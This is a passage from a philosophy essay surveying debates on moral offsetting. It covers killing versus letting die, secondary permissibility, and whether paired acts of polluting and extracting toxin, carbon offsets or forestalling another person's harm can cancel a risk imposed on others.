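Joe Carlsmith has a more general reason to doubt that any explanation of this kind will succeed. He discusses two cases in which either Maria or Wilfred will die. In one, Maria can save either herself or Wilfred. In the other, she can save herself only by running him over. It seems plausible that she is morally permitted to save herself in the first case but not in the second.

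Carlsmith asks what could make this difference important in itself, not just useful for a society to observe. He assumes that it would have to reflect something that one of the people involved has reason to care about. Wilfred doesn't seem to have such a reason. He objects to dying, and he wouldn't give up anything he values to die in an avalanche that someone failed to stop rather than one that someone started. A friend who spent money to arrange this for him would be wasting it. Maria doesn't seem to have such a reason either, since she may die because of the distinction.

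Wilfred might care about being wronged, but Carlsmith thinks appealing to this is circular. The distinction between killing and letting die must already matter for killing Wilfred to wrong him in a way that letting him die does not. One could also say that Wilfred simply has a stronger right against being killed, whether or not that right protects anything he has reason to care about. Carlsmith finds this an alienated picture of morality, with rules that nobody has any reason to want. He allows that the distinction may still be worth keeping for practical reasons, such as dividing responsibility.

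The objection looks even stronger when applied to replacement. C's two zaps are exactly alike, and it is hard to imagine him paying a penny to have A swap weights on B's machine instead of using her own. C does have an ordinary reason to care what A does after she stops B, because he will then get either 7 lb of pain or none. But if she takes the blue weight off first, he has the same sort of reason to want her to keep the red one.

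The best reply is probably that a victim can have reason to care about what others are entitled to do to him, even if he doesn't care which of two harms he suffers. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes a view on which constraints are rights that reflect the status of persons, which limits how others may pursue anyone's good. If stopping B entitled A to zap C, anyone who spared C some pain would be entitled to inflict the same amount on him later, whenever it suited them. C could object to others having that power over his body without first assuming that A's zap is wrong.

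Carlsmith could respond that C would lose nothing from the power, because he would never end up worse off than if those people had left him alone. This is true of his pain, but people also seem to care about who controls their bodies. The reply therefore has some force against Carlsmith. It supports Deigan less, because a person who wants control over his body may not want A adding weights to the scale either.

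### Compensation and prevention

Zap Replacement resembles paying compensation in advance. A benefits C by sparing him B's zap, then harms him by the same amount. If she had instead zapped him and given him $200 afterwards, he might also have been as well off as before. Deigan's constraint treats the two cases alike, since neither the money nor the earlier rescue reduces the pain from A's zap.

Offsetting a harm is different from preventing it. Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, gives the example of a parent who drops a child off at soccer practice and picks her up later. Leaving her there would be wrong, but because the parent picks her up, dropping her off does no harm. Foerster doesn't count this as moral offsetting, because he requires the bad act to be harmful even when the agent also does the good one. A's zap meets that requirement, since it hurts just as much when A also stops B.

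A could also have stopped B and then gone home. Foerster contrasts such cases with one in which you can reach five people in danger only by stepping on the foot of someone blocking the path. He thinks attempts at moral offsetting are questionable largely because the agent could do the good act without the bad one. He also distinguishes whether the bad act becomes permissible from whether the agent is a worse person overall. Someone might think A is no worse a person than if she had walked past, but still think she shouldn't have zapped C.

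Replacing a harm is in one respect easier to defend than compensating for it with money. A has spared C exactly what she goes on to inflict, so nobody has to decide how much money a zap is worth. But C has no more say in the exchange than he would if A zapped him and left cash on his doorstep.

### When a lesser harm may replace a greater one

Some replacements seem permissible. Suppose B is about to give C a 7 lb zap, and A can stop it only with a device that gives C a 2 lb zap. A makes a positive net contribution to a new harm, but C ends up 5 lb better off, and he couldn't have had the benefit without the harm. Frances Kamm's principle of secondary permissibility concerns less obvious cases, in which the agent could permissibly have done the greater harm herself.

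In *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, Pummer (2022) quotes Kamm's conditions for doing something that would be wrong if it were the agent's only option. The agent may do it if she does it "as a substitute for what we may permissibly do and could do" and it is in the best interests of the person she will harm.

Pummer illustrates this with a trolley about to kill five people. In Turn, you can save them only by turning the trolley onto one person, which kills him. In Hurl, you can save them only by hurling him at the trolley, which paralyses him from the waist down. Most people think you may turn the trolley in Turn but may not hurl him in Hurl, even though paralysis is the lesser harm. The usual explanation is that hurling him uses him as a means. Kamm (2004), in *Failures of Just War Theory*, reports Quinn's view that harming people in this way treats them as available to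 be used for our profit. In TurnHurl, where both options are open, the verdicts seem to switch, so that you may hurl him but may not turn the trolley.

An extra option can make an act wrong, which isn't surprising. Kamm points out that you may kill a murderer if this is the only way to stop him, but not if you could shoot him in the leg instead. It is more surprising that an extra option can make hurling someone permissible. Kamm's wording also causes a difficulty. She describes turning the trolley as something you may do, but in TurnHurl it seems that you may not.

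One could say instead that turning would have been permissible if it had been the only way to save the five. According to Pummer, Peter Graham has shown that this isn't enough. Suppose you can save the five either by killing someone as a means or by paralysing him as a means, and he would consent to being killed only if there were no other way to save the five. Killing him would have been permissible if it had been the only option, but this doesn't make it permissible to paralyse him now.

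Graham's own solution, as Pummer presents it, uses two conditions. Proportionality requires that a harm not be too large for the good it achieves, given how the two are causally related. Necessity requires that no less harmful option would achieve the same good, leaving aside options that proportionality rules out. Hurling is disproportionate by itself, but on Graham's solution that does not rule it out if a proportionate way of achieving the same good would harm the same person more. Turning the trolley then fails the necessity condition, because hurling is less harmful.

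None of this helps A in Zap Replacement. Her zap is no smaller than B's, it achieves no good, and she could not permissibly have inflicted B's zap on C herself. If she gave C 5 lb instead of 7, he would be better off than if she had walked past, but she could have stopped B without zapping C at all. In a similar case of Pummer's, someone is going to freeze or burn you to death for no good reason. If you say you would rather freeze, the killer must freeze you rather than burn you, but he is still not permitted to kill you.

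Pummer doesn't think a smaller injury is enough to make hurling the victim permissible, even in TurnHurl. The victim must also give what Pummer calls contrastive consent, which means agreeing to be hurled rather than have the trolley turned onto him. He need not agree to be harmed. If the victim refuses, Pummer thinks you may not hurl him, and you may turn the trolley after all. Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that hardly anyone says such a thing, and that if the victim were indifferent, you could surely choose to paralyse him rather than kill him. Graham thinks hurling him would be wrong at most if he actively preferred to be killed, and not even then if it would only break his arm.

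Graham also denies that harming someone as a means is worse in itself than harming him as a side effect. Suppose you could save a stranger from a broken toe either by turning a trolley onto one person, killing him, or by hurling another person at the trolley, paralysing him. Both would be wrong, but Graham thinks a conscientious person would prefer the second. He seems right that the victim doesn't have to say anything. Still, he and Pummer both allow that the victim's own view of the two harms can affect what others may do, which a count of net contributions leaves out.

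*Against substitutive harm (2016)* rejects Kamm's principle altogether, arguing that its victims are worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been. Whether they are worse off depends on what you would otherwise have done. If you would have turned the trolley, hurling the man at it saves his life, but if you would have let the five die, it paralyses someone who would have been unhurt. Kamm's extended version of the principle requires only that you or someone else could have done the greater harm. Pummer suggests that you must actually have been going to do it, which at least prevents people from justifying an injury by citing a greater harm they would never have done. But it also means that a person who is ready to kill the man by turning the trolley may hurl him at it, while a person who could never bring himself to turn it may not.

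## Offsetting a risk of harm

In the zap cases, A knows exactly what each weight will do to C. People who pollute rivers or the air usually know at most that they have made it more likely that someone will fall ill. If an agent can cancel an increase in pain with an equal decrease, perhaps she can cancel an increase in risk in the same way, before anyone is harmed.

### The boater and the town downstream

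In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether someone can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with another act that reduces the risk by the same amount. They answer that this only sometimes works, and they use a series of cases about a river to try to work out when.

The first case, Boating and Extracting, is the one Berkey discusses. A boater releases 100 units of a toxin and extracts 100 units on the same trip. Without the extraction, the trip would cause one expected death from cancer in the town downstream. For example, if the trip gave each of 1,000 townspeople an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, though the actual number could be zero or three.

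Barry and Cullity judge that the boater's conduct is permissible because the trip and the extraction together add no risk. They measure added risk against the Standard Baseline, which is the prospect of harm that the town would face if he performed neither action. Suppose the river already carries 500 units, so that the Standard Baseline is 500 units. The trip adds 100 units, which amount to one expected death, and the extractor removes 100, so the river still carries 500. If he went boating without the extractor, the river would carry 600 units, and the town would face one expected death more than the baseline.

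In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity explain that a prospect consists of the possible outcomes of an action, the harm in each outcome and the probability of each. An action that changes nobody's prospect imposes no risk on anyone, even if it changes who gets hurt. They compare the boater, whom they now call Meg, with her neighbour Peg, who goes rowing and releases nothing. Peg's oars stir the toxin already in the water, so she too may change who swallows it, but neither woman makes anyone more likely to fall ill. Barry and Cullity claim only that Meg adds no more risk than Peg does. They grant that Meg's conduct may be worse in some other respect, for example because she joins the boaters whose pollution harms the town, which is close to Baras's worry about harmful schemes.

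The relevant probabilities are those supported by the evidence we can reasonably expect the agent to have. If you fire a gun in a crowded street, it is no defence that a ballistics expert with perfect information could have predicted a miss. By the same standard, a boater whose reliable extractor breaks down without warning hasn't been reckless, but one who had good reason to think the extractor was broken has been, even if it happens to work.

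Their verdict on the boater also concerns only the risks imposed. Barry and Cullity call a set of acts "risk imposition permissible" if the risks it imposes don't make it wrong. It might still be wrong for another reason, such as that the boater should have done more to clean the river. In an article for The Conversation, they compare this kind of offsetting with a mining company that releases mercury into groundwater while cleaning the water to keep the mercury at a safe level. They think this can be a legitimate way to cancel the risk one imposes.

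### When the town has paid for the extraction

In Business Opportunity, the townspeople are worried about the toxin, so they pool their money and hire the boater to extract 100 units. He extracts them, then goes boating and puts 100 units back.

By the Standard Baseline, he has again done nothing to the town. The river would have carried 500 units if he had neither extracted any nor gone boating, and it now carries 500 − 100 + 100 = 500. But the town has paid for a river with 400 units in it, so it seems clear that he can't use the extraction he owed the town to offset his boat trip.

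Barry and Cullity therefore add a Moralized Baseline, for cases where some of the agent's acts carry out a duty he already had to reduce the risk. This baseline is the prospect that people would face if he carried out that duty and did none of the other acts in the set. In Business Opportunity, it is 500 − 100 = 400 units. The river ends up with 500, which is 100 units and one expected death more than the baseline. Barry and Cullity assume that the agent has no such duty in Boating and Extracting, so there the Moralized Baseline adds nothing to the first baseline.

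The hired boater could still go out on the river if he extracted 200 units. His trip would add 100 units, which the second 100 units of extraction would offset, so the river would carry 500 − 200 + 100 = 400 units, the level the town had paid for. If he extracted 150, the river would carry 450 units, and he would have offset only half of what his trip added.

Deigan's holistic constraint doesn't distinguish the two boaters, since each has a net contribution of 100 − 100 = 0. Someone who relied on it alone could say that the hired boater has broken an agreement, and that he would have broken it just as much by staying at home and not extracting anything. Barry and Cullity think instead that his conduct is wrong because of the risk he imposes. Both explanations imply that the hired boater acts wrongly, but Hill's objection to Barry and Cullity's view depends on the difference between them.

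Their full view is that a set of acts must not impose excessive risk relative to any of four baselines. Besides the two already described, there is an Attributional Baseline, for agents who stop someone else from polluting and pollute in his place, and one that combines the other three. Berkey rejects the Attributional Baseline but thinks the first two are right and fairly uncontroversial.

### A gun with an extractor

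Scott Hill argues in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting* that even the first boater acts wrongly. In his parallel case, Shooting and Extracting, you are holding a gun next to a crowd. The gun fires ordinary bullets, but it also has a switch that, while on, dissolves other people's bullets that would otherwise have killed someone. You are curious about how the gun works, so you turn the switch on and start firing recklessly, knowing that for each person you kill, the switch will save another.

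Suppose you kill three people and the switch saves three others. You obviously may not do this, yet you seem to have done everything Barry and Cullity ask of the boater. Three people would have died if you had done nothing, and three die now, so you meet the Standard Baseline. You also haven't stopped anyone else from shooting, since the bullets were already in the air, and the crowd hasn't paid you to dissolve them.

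A natural reply, from one of the referees whose comments Hill prints, is that you are obliged to flip the switch anyway, because it saves three lives and requires no sacrifice from you. The rescue then belongs in the Moralized Baseline, like the extraction the town paid for. In that baseline, all three bullets dissolve and you don't fire, so compared with it you have caused three extra deaths.

Hill accepts that this may be right, but points out that the switch on the boat is just as easy to flip. If easy rescues are obligatory, the boater's Moralized Baseline is 400 units rather than 500, and his trip is wrong for the same reason as in Business Opportunity. If easy rescues aren't obligatory, the shooter meets all the baselines. So Barry and Cullity must either give up their verdict on the boater or accept that the shooter doesn't impose risk impermissibly.

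They could try to accept the second option. Another referee points out that they might call the shooter's conduct wrong overall because he fails to reduce a risk he could easily reduce, not because of any risk he imposes. Hill replies that an opponent could then say the same about Business Opportunity. The hired boater leaves the toxin where it was before he came along, so perhaps his only fault is that he failed to reduce it. The Moralized Baseline would then be unnecessary. This reply seems right to me.

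A third comment is that Hill must show either that the boater worsens someone's prospect or that the boater can impose risk without worsening anyone's prospect. Hill answers that the trip worsens the town's prospect compared with leaving the extractor on and staying ashore, and that this is the right comparison because rescue is easy. Barry and Cullity can't reply that the net risk is zero, since they condemn the hired boater even though his net risk is also zero.

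### Trivial benefits and easy rescues

Hill gives the same three reasons why the agent acts wrongly in both cases. The agent imposes a serious risk for a trivial pleasure, he could easily have had that pleasure or a similar one without the risk, and he ought to have flipped the switch in any case. The shooter could test his gun somewhere secluded, and the boater could use a different lake or find another hobby.

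Hill combines these facts in a case called Buttons. Button A gives you as much pleasure as a martini. Button B gives you the same pleasure but imposes one expected cancer death on a neighbouring community. Button C removes one expected death from that community. You can press C with either A or B, but you can't press both A and B. Hill thinks it is wrong to press B and C, and this is hard to deny. Pressing A and C would give you the same pleasure, and the community would face one fewer expected death.

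However, Buttons doesn't show that offsetting a risk is worse than not imposing one. To show that, we would have to compare pressing B and C with pressing A alone. In both cases, you get your pleasure and the community faces the same risk as before. If C is obligatory, as Hill thinks, pressing A alone is also wrong. Meg is much like someone who presses B and C, and Peg, who goes rowing and leaves the extractor off, is much like someone who presses A alone. If Meg's fault is that the town could easily have had 400 units in its river, Peg has the same fault, although she has released nothing.

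Hill's other two facts might explain why Meg is worse, since Peg doesn't impose a risk for fun. But Barry and Cullity deny that Meg's two acts, taken together, impose any risk, so pointing out how little she gains from imposing one won't persuade them.

We can set easy rescue aside by making the switches expensive. Suppose that running the extractor or dissolving bullets costs so much that nobody is obliged to pay for it, but the boater and the shooter pay anyway. Both now meet the Moralized Baseline. The boater's conduct looks better than it did in Hill's version. The shooter still seems to act very wrongly, even though he saves as many people as he kills and was not obliged to save them. So Hill's counterexample still works, but easy rescue can no longer explain it, and a more obvious explanation is that the shooter kills people.

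A referee suggested something like this to Hill. A bullet comes from one gun and kills one person, but a boater's toxin mingles with everyone else's, and nobody can trace a cancer back to a particular trip. Hill replies with another version, Shooting and Extracting II, in which all the bullets mingle in the air and re-form into separate bullets before they land. He thinks firing into the crowd is no less wrong in this version. He may be right, but it is hard to have a reliable intuition about bullets that behave this way, and the more thoroughly they mingle, the more the case resembles poison in a well.

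Hill also replies that any moral difference between the gun and the boat doesn't matter, because Barry and Cullity's baselines don't reflect it. This is a good objection to the completeness of their theory. But it doesn't support Hill's conclusion that the boater acts wrongly, because the difference their baselines miss might be what makes his conduct acceptable.

Hill does not draw the same conclusion about ordinary carbon emissions. He cites an estimate that his lifetime emissions can be expected to shorten human life by six months in total. Someone who goes boating 300 times imposes 300 expected deaths on one small town and could avoid doing so by going elsewhere. To avoid emitting, Hill would have to give up flying, driving and many of the things that matter most to him. He thinks emitting is permissible, regardless of offsetting, because the sacrifice would be so large and the expected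 harm is comparatively small.

### Killing and raising the risk of death

Thomas Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*, gives an account of how the gun differs from some other ways of endangering people. He distinguishes increasing the risk that someone will die from increasing the risk that you will kill him. If Annie fires a gun in Ben's direction, she does both. In Roulette, she does only the first. A gunslinger is determined to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and a revolver with eight chambers. Before he loads it, Annie swaps his revolver for one with six chambers. He spins the cylinder, fires and kills Ben. Annie has raised Ben's risk of death from 4 in 8 to 4 in 6, but there was never any risk that she would kill him.

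Byrne calls this a mere risk imposition. He thinks the same distinction applies to other harms. For example, at a chaotic party, Annie carefully moves Ben's vase to the edge of a table, and an hour later someone bumps into the table and the vase falls. She made the vase more likely to break, but she was so careful that there was no risk of her breaking it.

Byrne takes it as obvious that Annie wrongs Ben in Roulette, but this doesn't settle whether she acts permissibly. If a kidnapper had threatened to kill her children unless she swapped the revolvers, swapping them might be permissible, though she would still have done something terrible to Ben.

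Byrne then asks why Annie wrongs Ben, and concludes that it is simply because she raised the risk that he would die. We can't explain the wrong by saying that Ben would have lived if Annie had left the revolvers alone. The gunslinger would have spun the other cylinder, and a tiny change in how hard he spun it would have decided whether a bullet came up. Byrne thinks there is no fact about exactly how hard he would have spun it, and so no fact about whether Ben would have lived. It also isn't clear that Annie caused Ben's death, and causing a death isn't enough to wrong someone anyway. If you send a friend to the shops and he accidentally runs someone over on the way, you haven't wronged the victim. Affecting whether Ben would die isn't enough either, because a bystander who caught the gunslinger's eye just before he spun the cylinder would have done that too, without wronging Ben.

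In Roulette Offset, Annie also steals one of the four bullets, so the gunslinger loads three bullets into six chambers. Ben dies as before. Swapping the revolvers raised his risk of death from 4 in 8 to 4 in 6, and stealing the bullet lowered it to 3 in 6, which is one half again. Byrne thinks that Annie hasn't wronged Ben, because he was no more likely to die than if she had never got involved.

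Annie may still have acted wrongly in some other way, for instance if she could have stolen the rest of the bullets without sacrificing anything. But on Byrne's view, she does not wrong Ben by failing to help him. This distinction between what Annie does to Ben and what she could easily have done for him answers part of Hill's objection.

### Why offsetting doesn't cancel a killing

Byrne then changes the case so that Annie does the killing. She fires a bullet into the air and prevents someone else from doing the same. Ben is walking nearby without a helmet, and the risk that a falling bullet will kill him is no higher than before. Annie's bullet lands on his head and kills him. Byrne thinks Annie has clearly wronged Ben, and would have done so even if she had prevented four other people from firing.

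He claims that offsetting prevents mere risk impositions, but no others, from wronging anyone. This seems to give the right answer about Hill's shooter, whose victims can still complain that he killed them, however many bullets he dissolves.

Byrne's best guess is that this is because mere risk is fungible, like money in a bank account. Suppose a philanthropist transfers $1,000 to PETA, an animal rights charity, and later hacks into its account and removes $1,000. A fur trader can't complain that she has made PETA richer, and it makes no sense to ask whether the dollars left in the account are hers. We can only compare the balance with what it would have been without her. Likewise, in Roulette Offset, it makes no sense to ask which part of Ben's one-in-two risk belongs to Annie. But once her own bullet has killed him, there is a further fact about what she did to him, and stopping other bullets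 doesn't change it.

Someone might object that Roulette Offset also involves a further fact, since Ben dies from a shot fired with the revolver that Annie supplied. Byrne doesn't think this matters morally. If it did, he argues, the exact time of Ben's death and exactly where the bullet hit him should matter too, and the innocent bystander who caught the gunslinger's eye may have changed both.

This approach differs from Deigan's, which depends on identifying what the red weight contributes to C's pain. A risk doesn't have parts that anyone can trace this way, so Byrne can say that Annie has done nothing to Ben that needs an excuse.

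### Does the boater poison anyone?

Byrne discusses a version of Barry and Cullity's case in which Annie drives a boat on a lake that supplies a town with water. The boat releases toxin, and she later filters out the same amount. Ben drinks some of the toxin from her boat. Byrne thinks Annie clearly wrongs Ben, because she poisons him, even though nobody could ever find out whose toxin he drank. Similarly, someone who infected another person with the plague by sneezing on him wronged him, even if no one at the time could have known it.

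Whether this is right depends on when someone counts as poisoning or killing another person. Byrne thinks that we can usually tell without a theory, and he doubts that anyone will find a general analysis. But he makes a tentative suggestion for hard cases, starting with one in which a gunslinger is practising with blanks and Annie secretly replaces one of them with a live round. The gunslinger aims at Ben, and the live round kills him. Byrne thinks that Annie has killed Ben, although someone else pulled the trigger. She created the risk to Ben in this case, whereas in Roulette he was already at risk of being shot and she only increased that risk.

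Byrne applies the suggestion to a case where Annie steals Ben's bicycle helmet and he cycles home without it. A car hits him, and he dies of a head injury that the helmet would have prevented. Byrne finds it very hard to say whether Annie killed him. Since helmets don't protect people perfectly, there was already some risk that a car would kill Ben. Annie only increased that risk, so perhaps she didn't kill him. If helmets made cyclists immune to cars, she would have created the risk, and Byrne thinks she would then have killed him.

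It isn't clear that this suggestion supports Byrne's verdict on the boater. If the lake already contained 500 units of toxin, Ben was already at risk of being poisoned by the lake, and Annie only increased that risk. Running the boat would then be like stealing a helmet, and her filter would cancel the wrong. She created a risk only if we describe it more narrowly, as the risk of being poisoned by toxin from her boat. But if we describe the risk in Roulette just as narrowly, as the risk of being shot with the revolver Annie supplied, she created that risk too, and Byrne denies that she killed Ben there. He admits that it is very hard to say which description of the means is relevant.

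He could reply that the boater is one of the plain cases, which don't need a test. The bullet in the air is surely one. Even if Ben was already at risk from other people's falling bullets, nobody would say that Annie only made his death more likely. The boater seems harder, because if Ben gets cancer from all the toxin he has drunk over the years, and only a small part of it came from Annie's boat, it is less obvious that she has poisoned him. Her case would then be much like Deigan's well, where he permits A to add poison along with the enzyme.

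### Carbon and the timing of offsets

Byrne's main application is to carbon offsets. He discusses Caspar Hare's objection to Broome. In Hare's example, a factory owner, Aggie, throws a barrel of toxic waste into a river and later retrieves a different barrel, which an upstream farm had thrown in. Her own barrel floats downstream and ruins Bertie's crop. Aggie hasn't made Bertie any more likely to lose his crop, but Hare says that she has wronged him, and that carbon offsetting is no better.

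Byrne agrees about the barrels but not about carbon. In his example, Annie flies across the Atlantic in her private jet and emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide. When she lands, she captures 10 tonnes from the atmosphere. A freak storm later floods Ben's house. Unlike Aggie, who ruined Bertie's crop, Annie didn't flood Ben's house, and there was never any risk that she would. Without the offset, she would only have increased the risk of a flood, and Byrne thinks an offset can cancel that kind of wrong.

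Byrne argues that, because the weather is chaotic, there is no fact about whether Ben's house would have flooded if Annie had stayed at home. If she had spent the weekend gardening, the storm might have depended on exactly how she moved her trowel. John and colleagues appeal to the same unpredictability against carbon offsets, because they worry that emitting and offsetting changes which harms occur. Byrne, however, thinks Ben could complain only about the risk, which is no higher.

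Byrne adds a condition about timing. In Double Roulette, two gunslingers play Russian roulette with Ben on the same day, each using a revolver with four bullets in eight chambers. Annie steals two of the first gunslinger's bullets, and he fires and misses. Hours later, she swaps the second gunslinger's revolver for one with six chambers, and he kills Ben.

Before Annie did anything, Ben's chance of surviving both games was 1/2 × 1/2, so his risk of death was 3/4. Removing two bullets from the first revolver lowered the risk to 1 − 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. Using a six-chamber revolver in the second game raises it back to 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 3/4. The decrease and the increase are equal if we calculate them in the morning. But Byrne thinks Annie obviously wrongs Ben. By the time she swaps the revolvers, he has already survived the first game, and she raises his risk in the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

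Byrne concludes that an agent offsets a mere risk imposition only if she makes both changes, in either order, before any of the corresponding risks has manifested. For a gunslinger, that means before he pulls the trigger. Carbon offsets can meet this condition because emissions take years to affect the climate, but an extractor that ran after the town had drunk the boater's toxin would not.

He isn't sure why timing matters so much, but he compares it to a charity shop with an honesty box. If Annie puts $10 in the box and leaves with a $10 dress, the two acts form a single transaction, and she has bought the dress. If she puts in $10 on Monday out of generosity and takes a $10 dress on Friday without paying, the two acts are separate, and she has made a donation and later stolen a dress.

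Double Roulette is also a problem for the Standard Baseline if we apply it in the morning to both of Annie's acts together, since the risk of death is 3/4 whether or not she performs them. Barry and Cullity could reply that her act in the evening should be judged by the evidence she has then, when she knows that the first revolver didn't fire. This seems right, but it means that a plan of two acts can add no risk even though one of them imposes a serious risk when the time comes to do it.

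Byrne ends with a more speculative example about meat. In a simple model from Kagan, a butcher orders 20 more chickens whenever he sells 20. Each purchase has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to 20 more chickens being raised and slaughtered, so the expected effect is one chicken. Byrne thinks that in a large industry there is often no fact about what would have happened without a given purchase, and that the buyer only raises the risk of harm. If so, Annie could offset buying a chicken by paying Ben $10 to have pasta instead of the chicken he was about to buy. Byrne says this depends on the risk being the only thing wrong with buying a chicken.

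### Three verdicts on the boater

Barry and Cullity's verdict is compatible with Byrne's. Barry and Cullity ask whether the boater is reckless or negligent, which depends on what he could reasonably expect when he set out, while Byrne asks what the boater did to the person who drank his toxin. Byrne allows that the trip may be permissible in some circumstances, and points out that Barry and Cullity don't discuss whether the boater wrongs anyone. But Hill contradicts Barry and Cullity, because he thinks the risk itself makes the trip impermissible.

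Suppose the boater fits a filter to his exhaust pipe, so none of his toxin gets into the river. Barry and Cullity would still say he imposes no risk, and Byrne would no longer have any reason to say he wrongs Ben. Hill could still criticise him if he didn't bother to switch on an extractor within reach, but the same would go for anyone sitting on the bank. Whether the boater removes his own toxin or someone else's matters a great deal for Byrne, but not for Barry and Cullity as long as everyone's prospect stays the same.

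Now suppose the boater has no filter, but he is taking a sick child to hospital and there is no other way to get there. He again runs the extractor and removes 100 units. Hill's complaint about trivial pleasures no longer applies, and the boater has surely acted permissibly. On Byrne's view, the boater has still wronged Ben if Ben drinks his toxin and falls ill. Byrne says that owing someone compensation is sometimes a mark of having wronged him, so Ben might have a claim against the boater in particular, even though the trip and the extraction together made Ben no more likely to fall ill. That would be easy to accept if a single dose from this boat had made Ben ill, but it is much harder to accept if he fell ill from the total amount of toxin in the river, which the boater did not change.

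## Stopping another agent's harm and doing it oneself

So far the boater has offset his trip by taking toxin out of the river. He could also try to offset it by keeping someone else's toxin from getting in. In Barry and Cullity's case Boating and Buying Off, A's neighbour Ned plans a boat trip that would release 100 units of toxin, and he does not intend to extract any. A pays Ned to cancel, then goes boating himself and releases 100 units.

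Barry and Cullity think A may not do this. The case resembles Zap Replacement, where A stops B from zapping C and then zaps C herself, but here A imposes a risk on a whole town and can't know who, if anyone, will fall ill.

### Leaving Ned out of the comparison

Suppose again that the river already carries 500 units. If A neither pays Ned nor goes boating, Ned takes his trip and the river carries 600. If A pays Ned and goes boating, it also carries 600. So the Standard Baseline, the prospect people would face without any of A's acts, is 600 units, and A adds nothing to it. The Moralized Baseline makes a difference only if A already had a duty to stop Ned. Berkey points out that there must be some price at which A has no duty to buy Ned off, and we can assume Ned charges that price.

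Barry and Cullity therefore add the Attributional Baseline, for cases where an agent's acts might prevent someone else from imposing a risk. It is the prospect people would face if the other person didn't impose that risk and the agent performed none of his own acts. In Boating and Buying Off, the baseline is 500 units, because neither man goes boating. A gets no credit for keeping Ned at home, and he leaves the river with 600 units, which means one more expected death than the baseline.

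Berkey says their fourth baseline, the Combined Baseline, combines the other three for cases that share their features. The natural way to combine them is to suppose that the agent carries out any duty he already had to reduce the risk, does nothing else in the set, and faces no one else whose risky act he could prevent. The other three baselines aren't enough for a case with all these features. For example, the town has hired A to extract 100 units. He extracts them, pays Ned to stay at home and goes boating, so the river carries 500 − 100 + 100 = 500 units.

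The Standard Baseline is 600 units, because Ned would have gone boating if A had done nothing. The Moralized Baseline is 500, because it assumes that A extracts the 100 units he owes and that Ned's boating adds 100. The Attributional Baseline is also 500, because it assumes that Ned stays at home and A does nothing. A meets all three baselines, although he has put back the toxin that the town paid him to remove. The Combined Baseline is 400, because it assumes that A extracts 100 units and nobody goes boating. Compared with that baseline, A has added one expected death.

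### Sequestering and forestalling

Barry and Cullity distinguish offsetting by sequestering, which removes harmful material already in the environment, from offsetting by forestalling, which prevents someone else from releasing it. Berkey illustrates the difference with two airline passengers. Amy pays for trees that will capture as much carbon dioxide as her share of the flight emitted. Craig pays for cleaner cooking stoves, so that other people will emit less than they would have with their old ones. Barry and Cullity think that only Amy's kind of offset can remove the risk a passenger has to answer for, even if the atmosphere ends up the same either way.

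It is hard to say exactly where sequestering begins. Suppose Ned goes boating after all, and A follows close behind and filters out his 100 units as they enter the water. This is sequestering, so A can count it towards a trip of his own. If A instead fits a cartridge inside Ned's exhaust pipe, the toxin never reaches the river. A has then apparently forestalled a risk and gets no credit, although the town drinks the same water in both cases. Hill relies on this feature of the Attributional Baseline when he has his shooter dissolve bullets that other people have already fired. The shooter would have failed the test if he had jammed their guns a second earlier instead.

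A defender of the distinction could say that once the toxin has left Ned's boat, his act is over and he is responsible for it, while A is only dealing with a polluted river. Before that, Ned could still change his mind, and A can cite Ned's trip in his own defence only by treating Ned's future wrongdoing as a fact of nature. This argument has some force, but the length of the boat's exhaust pipe seems too minor a detail to make such a large moral difference.

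Other accounts of offsetting don't draw the line here. If keeping toxin out of the river counts as lowering the amount in it, A's net contribution is −100 + 100 = 0, and Deigan's constraint seems to permit the trip. Byrne thinks Annie can make up for swapping the revolvers in Roulette Offset by stealing a bullet before the gunslinger can load it, which is more like forestalling than sequestering. He wouldn't excuse A's boat trip, but that is because he thinks boaters poison whoever drinks their toxin, so extracting 100 units of someone else's toxin wouldn't excuse it either.

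### Taking advantage of Ned

Berkey agrees that A acts wrongly in Boating and Buying Off, but explains it differently. Part of his explanation is that A's trip has everything wrong with it that Ned's would have had. A is also taking advantage of Ned. If nobody had invented a toxin extractor, nobody would be permitted to go boating, since no amount of fun could justify an expected death. A's only defense would be that Ned was about to do the same thing. A would be using Ned's bad intentions to gain a permission that he wouldn't have if Ned were a better person.

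Other people's bad intentions sometimes make an otherwise wrong act permissible. For example, a third party may injure someone to stop him from committing a murder. But Berkey replies that the intended victim's interests justify the injury, whereas A's trip benefits only A and anyone he takes along.

If this explanation is right, it should matter whether A could have gone boating without relying on Ned's intentions. In Berkey's next case, A can either spend $100 running an extractor that removes 100 units or pay Ned $100 to stay at home. Barry and Cullity's view implies that A's trip is permissible if he extracts but impermissible if he pays Ned, for the same reason as when there were no extractors. Berkey finds this implausible because A could have gone boating for $100 whatever Ned was planning, so he gains nothing from Ned's plans. Berkey grants that extracting might be morally better,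 and perhaps even required, but thinks paying Ned would be a much less serious wrong than in the original case.

Now suppose Ned will stay at home for $50, while the extractor still costs $100. Berkey thinks that going boating after paying Ned $50 is worse than doing so after paying him $100, though he suspects that not everyone will share this intuition. The difference is puzzling, because the town faces the same risk in both cases, and it doesn't matter that Ned gets less money for not doing something he shouldn't do anyway. Berkey thinks it is worse because Ned's wrongful plans now save A $50. He proposes the general principle that one person's wrongful intentions should not make it easier or cheaper for others to impose risks permissibly.

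Berkey's strongest case against Barry and Cullity adds a mixed option. The river already carries 1,000 units, which amount to ten expected deaths. A can extract 100 units for $100, pay Ned $50, or pay Ned $50 and spend another $50 to extract 50 units.

| What A does besides boating | Toxin in the river | Expected deaths | Attributional Baseline | Deaths A adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts 100 units | 1,000 + 100 + 100 − 100 = 1,100 | 11 | 1,100 | 0 |
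| Pays Ned | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 | 11 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Pays Ned and extracts 50 units | 1,000 + 100 − 50 = 1,050 | 10.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

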